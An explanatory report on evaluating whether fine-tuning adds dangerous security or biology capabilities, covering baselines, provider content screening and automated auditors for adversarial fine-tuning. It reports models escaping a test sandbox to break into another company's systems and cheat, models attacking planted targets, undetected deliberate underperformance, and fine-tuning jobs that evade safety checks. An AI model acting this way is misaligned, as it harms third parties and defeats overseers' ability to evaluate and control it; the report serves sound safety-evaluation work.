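# Testing whether fine-tuned models add dangerous capabilities in specialised domains

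## What it means for fine-tuning to add a dangerous capability

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Developers use it to specialise a general model. The model they start from is called the base model, and it is usually a finished product that has already had safety training. A model fine-tuned for one field, such as computer security or the life sciences, is called a domain-adapted model.

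In both fields, useful knowledge can also be used to cause harm. A model that learns to find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. Companies, academic researchers and governments have therefore tried to determine, mostly before release, whether a particular round of fine-tuning made a model more dangerous. Their results are hard to compare because a fine-tuned model can produce more harmful material than its base model for reasons that have little to do with capability.

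### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good response, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its own responses resemble the examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who tune the company's models, sets a minimum of only ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. It also advises customers to hold some data back from training and use it to check whether the tuned model performs better than the base model. A test for dangerous capabilities needs the same comparison, but with harmful tasks instead of the customer's own.

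In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer supplies tasks and a grader, a program that gives each response a numerical score, instead of fixed answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the process: the model produces several responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method suits any field where a computer can check whether a response succeeded. Computer security is one such field, because an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either gives access to the machine or doesn't. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives this as one reason the threat from AI has grown faster in computer security than in other domains.

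OpenAI warns that reinforcement fine-tuning will not improve a model with a 0% success rate at a task, because the samples contain no good answer to reinforce. Much of what it adds is therefore reliability, and whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Suppose a base model completes some attack once in fifty tries and the tuned model nine times in ten. A tester who gives each model a single try will probably see the base model fail and the tuned model succeed, and will report a new ability. An attacker willing to make fifty tries already had that ability, but it is effectively new for an attacker who gets only one chance before the defenders notice.

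### Ability, willingness and conduct

Fine-tuning can change what a model is able to do, what it agrees to do, and whether it follows its instructions. These changes are easy to confuse in test results.

Fine-tuning adds ability when the tuned model can solve tasks that the base model could not solve however it was prompted. Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to carry out requests it would otherwise refuse. Developers train commercial models to decline certain requests, and the share of requests a model declines is its refusal rate. Fine-tuning can lower that rate deliberately, because a security product that will not discuss exploits is of little use to defenders, or accidentally, because the training data contains no refusals. In either case, the tuned model will score higher on a test of harmful tasks even if it has gained no ability. To measure ability without the effect of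 refusals, developers build and test a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained not to refuse.

Models' conduct became a pressing concern in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal security evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation, though nobody had asked them to do any of this. The break-in required skill, but an equally skilled model that stayed more reliably within its task would have done no damage. CSIS separates capability from misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers and users did not intend, since a criminal can do great harm with an obedient model, while a disobedient one may be too weak to matter.

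These properties can move in different directions at once, so a test of one may not predict the others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares a new model, Astra, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, but it was less willing to help with hacking. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for Sol. To test conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. With production safeguards off, Sol went for the targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra is a new general model, not a fine-tuned specialist, and the figures are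 OpenAI's own.

### Three baselines

A claim that a fine-tuned model is more dangerous needs a baseline. Capability gain is how much better the fine-tuned model performs than its base model when refusals don't limit either model's performance. Both models attempt the same tasks with the same tools, and the comparison doesn't require human participants.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them, so measuring it requires human participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes the usual design in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with existing resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the groups do.

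Such trials can give very different answers about the same field. In one study that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the group with the model would have.) Yet a trial in which 153 people did the laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The results are compatible because the first study tested writing a protocol and the second tested laboratory work. The second trial was also small and used models from mid-2025, so it does not rule out a modest effect then or a larger one now.

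Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what is possible with existing models and tools. It is measured against the best alternative an attacker could already get, which may be a rival company's product or an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune. A specialist model may therefore be far more capable than a weak base model but add almost no marginal risk, if something stronger is already freely available. A gain of a few points over the strongest existing model could matter much more.

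This baseline moves as new models are released. If every developer measures against last month's best release, each new model adds only a little, but many small additions can amount to an increase in capability that nobody would have approved in one step. OpenAI uses a fixed date instead. In the biological category of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, the standard is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of the current kind existed. A fixed date keeps the standard from drifting, but a model can then meet it while adding nothing to what competitors already offer.

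### A worked example

How much refusals can distort a comparison is easiest to see with numbers. The following ones are invented.

A company fine-tunes a model for computer security and runs a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, scored by how many tasks it solves. The base model solves 30 of 100 tasks and the fine-tuned model solves 60, so fine-tuning seems to have doubled the model's ability. The company then tests a helpful-only version of the base model.

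| Version | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Base model, as sold | 30 |
| Base model, helpful-only version | 55 |
| Tuned model | 60 |

Removed refusals account for 25 points of the apparent 30-point gain, because the base model could solve those tasks but declined to. The other 5 points are a gain in ability. This assumes that the tuned model refused none of the 100 tasks. If it still refused some, the company would also need a helpful-only version of the tuned model, and the true gain in ability might be larger.

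Even the 5-point difference is uncertain. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.55 × 0.45 / 100) + (0.60 × 0.40 / 100), or about 7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −9 to +19 points. The data are therefore consistent with tuning having made the model anything from slightly worse to much better.

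To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2475 + 0.24) / 0.05², or about 1,500, tasks per model. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce that number. For example, just under 500 tasks would be enough if, in every 100, the tuned model solved 10 that the helpful-only version missed and missed 5 that the helpful-only version solved. Running the original 100 tasks fifteen times would not be enough, because repeated tries measure how reliably a model solves those tasks and provide little information about others. Realistic tests are often far smaller, such as one that OpenAI built for Astra, which contains 20 vulnerabilities.

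The 25 points can matter, depending on who could already use the ability behind the refusals. If the base model is open-weight, anyone with modest skill can train the refusals away, so those points were available before the company fine-tuned it. If the base model is available only through the company's own service, the refusals were a real barrier, and fine-tuning removes it for everyone who can use the tuned model. This is the argument for trusted access, which means releasing a model only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

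Even a helpful-only version does not reveal everything a model can do, because scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting or training. If the tuned model gets a well-equipped hacking environment and the base model gets a bare prompt, some of the measured gain comes from the environment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard for elicitation, which makes their results hard to compare. The most thorough form of elicitation is to deliberately fine-tune a model for harm and test what it can then do, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Low scores may also reflect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra, reports that the model could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to in adversarial tests.

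### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Companies have written capability thresholds into their policies to decide how to respond to a measured gain. These are levels of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Policies could instead use the amount of computing power that went into a model, which is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger, or a direct estimate of risk, which would be the right quantity if anyone could estimate it reliably. Ability is a compromise between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum found it to be the most common choice for computer security.

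OpenAI sets two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) It is also Critical if it can devise new strategies for attacking such targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

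At the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. At that level, the 2025 policy also called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

Neither level is defined relative to a base model, so fine-tuning can add a great deal of ability to a weak model and still leave it well short of High, or add very little to a strong model and move it past the threshold. The definitions also call for different evidence in different fields. High in biology refers to what a novice can do with help, so testing for it means measuring uplift. Both cyber levels refer to what the model does, which suits capability evaluations.

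OpenAI's models moved up this scale within a year. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player hacks into a practice system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan as though each new model could be High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definitions, but these may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety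 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the policy.

OpenAI judged Astra on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. The company therefore built the test of 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and Astra again did far better than Sol. Experts then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI says that its published scores are for the version of Astra available to approved defenders, while ordinary customers get a more restricted configuration.

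### Why a high score is not yet a risk estimate

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after declaring it Critical. The company reasoned that its safeguards, which include refusals, automatic monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions, had reduced the risk of severe harm enough. This reasoning is coherent because the level describes what the model can do, while the decision to release it also depends on who can get it to do so. But the judgement is open to doubt, especially as OpenAI also wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and assessed the safeguards. This is the usual argument for an external evaluator, a tester independent of the company that made the model.

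Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, then at Cisco, made the general argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), before any model had come near these levels. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since criminals are more likely to adopt a tool that works. It does not measure whether the tool saves them money, whether it evades existing defences, or how much damage they could do with it.

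Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Language models write such emails well, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. An industry group saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. It seems that writing the email was never the hard part. The two researchers also tested chatbots as assistants to an attacker and found that they complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate, so a test of willingness would have made them look more dangerous than a test of ability. They rated the risk as moderate, but that rating is nearly two years old, and we can infer little from it about a model that can break into a hardened browser unaided. Their reasoning holds up better, and it also implies that a model with a mediocre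 score can pose a serious risk if it is cheap and very many people use it.

### Testing for ability and screening for content

Capability evaluations are slow and expensive, and most fine-tuned models never undergo one. They commonly get a category-level check instead, which automatically tests text for listed kinds of prohibited content, such as violence or self-harm. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for instance, checks finished models against 13 such categories and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them.

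A capability evaluation gives a model a task with a condition for success, lets it work, often with tools and over many steps, and records whether the condition holds at the end. A category-level check takes a piece of text, such as a training example or a model's reply to a test prompt, and records whether it belongs to a forbidden category. The check doesn't show whether instructions would work, and the evaluation doesn't show whether a text is cruel or obscene.

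A model can do well on a test for harmful content and badly on a test for dangerous capabilities. For example, a model tuned to find memory errors in browser code produces program code and dry technical commentary, with nothing hateful, sexual or violent in it. If the prompts read like a security engineer's ordinary work, its output may not be flagged even for illicit advice. The model could pass every content category and still be close to the High capability threshold. A model tuned on crime novels might fail for violence without having become better at hacking or anything else dangerous.

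Refusals make matters worse because they can hide a dangerous capability from both methods. When a model refuses to write an exploit, the category-level check finds nothing objectionable and records a pass, while the capability evaluation records an unsolved task. A highly skilled model that refuses consistently will therefore look safe on both until somebody finds a prompt, or a few dozen training examples, that stops it refusing.

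## Azure OpenAI and OpenAI fine-tuning services: screening by harm category

Most companies that fine-tune a commercial model upload a file of examples to a provider, which runs the training and hosts the finished model without giving them its parameters. The provider can therefore check the data before training and the model before anyone uses it. Microsoft does both automatically on Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does both on its own platform.

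Microsoft and OpenAI both sell fine-tuning as a way to improve a model's performance. Microsoft recommends it for specialised fields such as medicine, finance and law, and recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for mathematics, chemistry and physics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A customer who follows this advice in chemistry or computer security is trying to make the model more capable in that field, but the automatic checks on both platforms screen for categories of harm rather than for capability gains.

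### A fine-tuning job on Azure

Suppose a firm that sells tools for finding software flaws wants a specialist model. It uploads 2,000 security exercises to Azure, each of which pairs faulty code with an explanation of the fault.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a first check that runs while Azure imports the file. The service looks for harmful content in four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The customer receives a message that the data "failed RAI [responsible AI] checks for harm types", followed by the names of the categories and a request to fix the data and try again. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job.

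Microsoft grades text in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Its fine-tuning documentation does not give the level at which a job fails, but the default limit for deployed models is medium. The categories are broader than their names suggest. Medium violence includes threats, graphic descriptions of death, historical references to the Holocaust that do not endorse it, and instructions for violent acts against people or infrastructure. Those instructions are the closest the four categories come to covering dangerous capabilities. The firm's exercises contain none of this material, so the file passes.

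After training, Azure tests the model by simulating a conversation with it and looking for harmful replies in the same four categories. According to Microsoft's notes on Azure's safety evaluations, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned for the purpose generates hostile prompts, and another GPT-4o model grades the resulting text for risk. If the rate of harmful replies is above an acceptable level, Azure blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories caused the failure. Azure again doesn't charge for the failed run, and the customer can revise the training data and resubmit the job.

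A model can fail this test even if its training data passed the scan. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM found that fine-tuning could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards even when customers did not intend it, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Customers cannot change the thresholds for the model test. Microsoft says it stores only the verdict (deployable or not deployable) and keeps no training data as part of the evaluation. This protects the customer's privacy, but the stored verdict doesn't show whether the tuned model did better or worse than its base model, even on the four categories.

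### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI also screens the training file and then tests the finished model. The test covers 13 categories: advice, harassment/threatening, hate, hate/threatening, highly-sensitive, illicit, propaganda, self-harm/instructions, self-harm/intent, sensitive, sexual/minors, sexual, and violence. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI tells the customer which categories a blocked model failed.

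| | Azure OpenAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of training data | Four harm categories, with a severity limit | Moderation against OpenAI's usage policies |
| Test of the finished model | Simulated conversation, same four categories | 13 categories |
| What blocks deployment | Harmful replies above an acceptable rate | Too many failed examples in any category |
| Test of cyber or biological ability | None listed | None listed |

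Two of OpenAI's categories come closer to covering dangerous capabilities than anything on Azure's list. "Illicit" covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts (OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift"), and "advice" covers guidance that violates the company's policies. A tuned model that readily explained how to break into a company's network would presumably fail the screening in one of these categories, even if the explanation was wrong.

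In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers report getting an error message when a test called "refusals_v3" crashed while running on categories such as hate, illicit and sexual. If the name is accurate, OpenAI sends the tuned model prompts that it ought to refuse and counts how often it complies, which would measure the model's willingness to help with harmful requests rather than its ability to do so.

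Both companies look at dangerous capabilities elsewhere. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk and may cut off users whose biological or chemical activity looks suspicious. This is a check on what people ask for, and it covers a different model, since the supervised fine-tuning guide offers only the older GPT-4.1 family. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out a process for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, with expert risk models to guide the testing. Microsoft's description of its fine-tuning checks mentions only the four content categories. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations of a tuned model as well, though it frames this as a way to make sure the model suits their purpose. (What the law requires of platforms and customers is a separate matter.)

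OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will shut down along with the base model on January 14. Microsoft, by contrast, advertised that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so customers who want to tune OpenAI's models will increasingly depend on Azure's checks.

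### Harmless data that fails

Customers notice screening errors when legitimate work is rejected. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a fine-tuning job that failed because Azure had found violence in the training data. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and needed the flagged examples to teach it to recognise threats. Microsoft had already given the organisation permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not extend to the training data.

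Fiction causes similar trouble. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes an attempt to train GPT-4o on conversations that included dialogue from films and television. After Azure rejected the file for violence, Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, but Azure rejected the cleaned file for the same reason. The posted script defines a strict threshold of 0.001 but never applies it, so Cohen removed only what the tool flagged by default. Still, the episode suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI apply different standards for violence. Cohen also complained that Azure did not identify the offending lines.

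OpenAI's customers report the same problem on its own platform. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, an October 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer says that OpenAI rejected a training file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing in it. Another thread, from August 2025, has nearly the same complaint in its title, and OpenAI's list of fine-tuning threads includes one about a set of maths problems that failed on safety grounds.

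These are customers' own accounts, and nobody outside the companies has seen most of the files. People don't post on a support forum when a job goes through, so we can't tell from the complaints how common such errors are. The most informative one is *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, also from October 2025, because the customer repeated an earlier job with the same data, settings and random seed. The job passed the first time and failed the second. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from recurring. The check had probably changed while the model had not, in which case a pass on one date may not mean the same as a pass on another.

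### Skills that pass

The security firm's exercises have the opposite problem, because the filter accepts them all. No single exercise would turn a novice into a hacker, but the model learns from the whole set, and a filter that grades the severity of individual passages cannot measure their combined effect. If Microsoft lowered the limit from medium to low, Azure would reject more history and film dialogue but still accept all 2,000 exercises.

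Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training on harmless material can raise a model's performance in a hazardous field. A provider that wants to know whether a fine-tuning job has done this therefore has to test the finished model.

*Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced rankings that Microsoft publishes to help Azure customers choose a model. One ranking uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. A higher score means that the model knows more about dangerous subjects. The main safety ranking uses HarmBench, which mostly tests willingness by recording how often a model can be brought to produce harmful material, including help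 with cybercrime and with chemical or biological weapons.

Nothing in Microsoft's description of its fine-tuning checks suggests that customers' tuned models are given the WMDP test. The leaderboard is for customers who are choosing a model, so its scores describe models before the customer's training. It would be simple to give the same questions to the base model and the tuned model, and a clearly higher score for the tuned model would be evidence that training had added hazardous knowledge.

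A higher WMDP score would be hard to act on, though, because a good model for biologists ought to know more biology, and Microsoft could not block every model whose score went up. The test could also miss gains in practical skill, since a model may become much better at carrying out a long attack without learning any new facts about security. Liu concedes that most safety benchmarks either no longer distinguish between strong models or poorly fit the risk they are meant to measure. WMDP would be more useful for deciding which tuned models deserve a proper capability evaluation.

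### An automated auditor

Researchers have tried to build a check that is more thorough than a content filter but still cheap enough to run on every fine-tuning job. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave a language model tools to investigate a job and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor could read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question the base and tuned models side by side, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. It could also write code and adapt the benchmark prompts to what it found in the training data.

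The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to engage with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Anyone automating tests of life-sciences models will face the same difficulty.

The auditor was tested on eight adversarial fine-tuning jobs, designed to make a model misbehave, and five benign ones. Each audit was repeated 20 times with each combination of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in all. Every adversarial job had gone through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and evaded its checks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the adversarial datasets. In one of the others, it flagged none of the adversarial examples, only ordinary text from a public dataset, including a passage of reflections on death.

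With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of adversarial jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 1% of the benign ones. Other combinations did worse at that rate, but some were more stable:

| What the auditor could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
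| Training data, both models and adapted harmful prompts | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits using data and models, reviewed by another auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The headline result depends on very little data. Five benign jobs with 20 audits each make 100 audits, so a false-positive rate of 1% is one false alarm. The auditor with all its tools flags about 90 of 160 adversarial audits if one false alarm is allowed, but only about 10 if none is. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5.4%, and even that range assumes that repeated audits of the same job are independent. A provider might do better with one of the combinations that still perform well when no false alarms are allowed.

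One false alarm was a benign job that trained a model on links between proteins and disease. It received high risk scores because the auditor flagged the dataset as false medical information, not because the model had become better at biology. Another benign job used insecure code written for teaching, much like the security firm's exercises. Egler and colleagues counted it as benign because it did not make the model misbehave more generally, but they acknowledged that an adversary could get exploits from it. Whether a high score for that job is a mistake depends on whether the provider wants to detect bad intent or dangerous ability.

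The auditor's instructions mostly covered conduct: whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether it responds harmfully to innocent ones, and whether the misbehaviour spreads beyond one subject. They also covered whether harmful replies were specific and convincing, which is at least related to ability. But the auditor judged this by reading the replies. It gave the models no tasks with a checkable result, such as exploiting a test system, so it could not tell whether a plausible exploit would work.

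More recent methods examine the model's internals. *CANARY* (2026) argues that tests of a model's output miss harmful training when only 1 to 5% of the examples are contaminated, and compares the internal states of models instead. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) scores a model using the changes that training made to its parameters. When 5% of the training served a harmful objective, the score ranked a harmful model above a benign one 99.5% of the time. These methods suit companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which host both the base model and the tuned one.

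These methods still do not test skill. In one comparison, the October study trained pairs of models on the same prompts and changed only whether the target responses complied or refused, so the score measured compliance. There is no reason to expect that score to flag a model that had learned to exploit software from innocuous exercises. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which compares a tuned model's output with its base model's, found that the effects of benign fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from those of deliberate poisoning. That is a serious problem for a fine-tuning service, because all of its customers are trying to change the model.

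### A thousand false alarms

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when few jobs are malicious. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider handles 100,000 fine-tuning jobs in a year and 100 of them are adversarial. At the rates that Egler and colleagues reported, the auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 adversarial jobs. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. About one in 19 of the 1,055 flagged jobs would be adversarial.

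If the false-positive rate were actually 5.4%, there would be nearly 5,400 false alarms and only about 1% of flags would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms and more than a third of flags would be correct. Five benign models are too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth, so measuring the false-positive rate on a large sample of real customers' jobs is more urgent than raising the detection rate by a few percentage points.

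The harm from a thousand false alarms depends on what the provider does with them. Blocking every flagged job, as Azure and OpenAI do when a job fails their category checks, would turn away about 18 legitimate customers for each adversarial one. If one employee spent an hour reviewing each flagged job, the year's alarms would take about seven months, which a large company could afford.

The calculation would change if the provider looked for capability gains instead of bad intent. It would then need to find every job that made a model substantially better at something dangerous. There would be more of these jobs, and most would come from honest customers. A flag on the security firm's model would be correct even though the firm had done nothing wrong, and it would give the provider a reason to check who could use the model rather than accuse the firm of an attack.

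### The case for cheap checks

When Microsoft introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4, it said its automatic checks were partly meant to prevent "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. Screening for four content categories is a narrow defence against that. Tests for hateful or violent replies are well suited to catching a more common danger, which is that a customer's chatbot will abuse its users or encourage them to harm themselves. Most customers have no plans to build anything with dangerous scientific or technical abilities.

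The checks also run without specialists. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports nearly 2,500 reviews of its own generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft says that hundreds of customers have used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each customer can submit many fine-tuning jobs, and a single job may contain only a few dozen examples. A full capability evaluation for each job would need experts to design the tasks and remove the effect of refusals, and would often cost far more than the training.

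Egler and colleagues spent about $1 on each basic automated audit, compared with an average of $120 for a fine-tuning job. The basic audit performed poorly, but even the version that reviews ten audits would probably cost only about a tenth as much as the job. The uncertain rate of false alarms is a better reason for caution than the price.

Providers can also argue that the models they now let customers tune are too weak for fine-tuning to add much risk, whatever the models learn. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are well behind the models that OpenAI classifies as High, and a criminal who wanted a model specialised in hacking would do better to start from a strong open-weight model, where no provider screens the training. The argument is plausible for these models, but it would fail if a provider offered fine-tuning for a much stronger one under the same checks.

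A provider could keep the cheap checks and also check whether each job involves computer security, biology or chemistry. Most jobs would not, and would go through as they do now. For the rest, the provider could compare the tuned model with its base model on a modest set of practical tasks and reserve expert evaluation for models that show large gains. With a closed model, only a company that controls the base model can make this comparison properly, because customers cannot remove the base model's refusals to find out what it could already do.

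## Models tuned on security data: what safety benchmarks measured

Researchers who work with open-weight models can compare a tuned model properly with its base model, which customers of a fine-tuning service cannot do. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), from the University of Kent, tuned seven open-weight models on computer security data and tested each one before and after. Every model got better at answering security questions and scored much worse on safety. The lower safety scores don't show that the training made the models more dangerous, because the tests mostly checked whether a model could be tricked or would produce objectionable content, and none checked whether it could carry out an attack.

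### How the Kent team trained and tested its models

ElZemity and colleagues built their dataset in eight stages. They collected security standards, research papers, vulnerability reports, hacking exercises, phishing campaigns, malware and known exploits. They discarded irrelevant material, turned the rest into instructions with matching responses, and sorted these into eight kinds of attack. ElZemity checked a sample by hand. The team then added examples meant to challenge a model's safeguards, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 to improve the wording, and assembled the final set of 54,928 instruction-response pairs. Malware makes up 35% of the pairs, phishing and other social engineering 25%, and zero-day exploits 8%.

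The seven models ranged from Phi 3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Llama 2 70B. Each went through the whole dataset ten times.

The team measured ability with CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge. Accuracy on the full set of 10,000 questions rose by an average of 14 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. Phi 3 Mini scored about 5% before tuning, although guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the scoring method probably failed to recognise most of its answers.

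The figures for Llama 3 8B are also uncertain. The results table shows a rise from 38.75% to 82.50% on an 80-question version of the test. But where the team explains how it calibrated the scoring on this model, it gives a baseline of 81.25%, which would make the gain a single question. (The lower baseline may still be correct, since 81.25% is also the table's figure for Llama 3.1 8B.)

The team based its safety tests on the security organisation OWASP's list of ten risks in applications built on language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote hostile prompts for 25 weaknesses, and a testing tool called DeepEval varied each prompt with 11 techniques, such as encoding the text or spreading the request over several turns. GPT-4o graded the replies to these 275 attacks, and each category received a score from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

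Scores fell in every category for every model. Llama 3.1 8B had some of the largest falls:

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Before | After | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, 10,000 questions | 71.25% | 88.50% | Ability: knowledge of security |
| Prompt injection | 0.95 | 0.15 | Resistance to manipulation |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 0.90 | 0.25 | Resistance to manipulation: leaks of private data or hidden instructions |
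| Data and model poisoning | 0.93 | 0.20 | Mostly refusal: toxic, graphic or illegal content |
| Improper output handling | 0.94 | 0.35 | A mixture of refusal and accuracy |
| Excessive agency | 0.92 | 0.25 | Conduct: staying within permissions |
| Misinformation | 0.95 | 0.25 | Factual reliability |
| Unbounded consumption | 0.94 | 0.40 | Conduct: runaway output |

The category names can be misleading. The "data poisoning" tests checked for bias, toxicity, illegal activity and similar content, much as Azure's category checks do, although the term normally means corrupting a model's training data. The team had no separate tests for "supply chain" and inferred that score from other categories.

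Scores fell most steeply on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input so that it follows them instead of its operator's. A security assistant that reads suspicious emails and files will often encounter such instructions. A score of 0.15 should seriously concern a company that plans to deploy the model, since an attacker could turn it against the company, but it does not show that the model would be more useful for attacking others.

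### A second test and a proposed remedy

The same researchers then repeated the experiment with a different testing tool. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) explain that the dataset describes attacks in steps and pseudocode but contains no working harmful code. Such material seems more likely to teach a model to discuss attacks than to carry them out.

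ElZemity and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a small version of DeepSeek R1, this time with three passes through the data. They tested the models with garak, an open-source tool from Nvidia that runs a fixed set of attacks. The 14,395 test cases covered seven of the ten OWASP categories, and the team averaged the results over five runs. They call this an independent validation. The tool is independent of the first study, but the team and the dataset are the same.

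As a remedy, they used DeepSeek-R1 to reword every pair in the dataset, adding warnings about misuse, statements about the law, and explanations of how defenders could use the information, while keeping the technical content. They chose DeepSeek-R1 partly because it had weaker safeguards than its competitors, several of which had refused to process the material. They then trained fresh copies of the four models on the reworded data.

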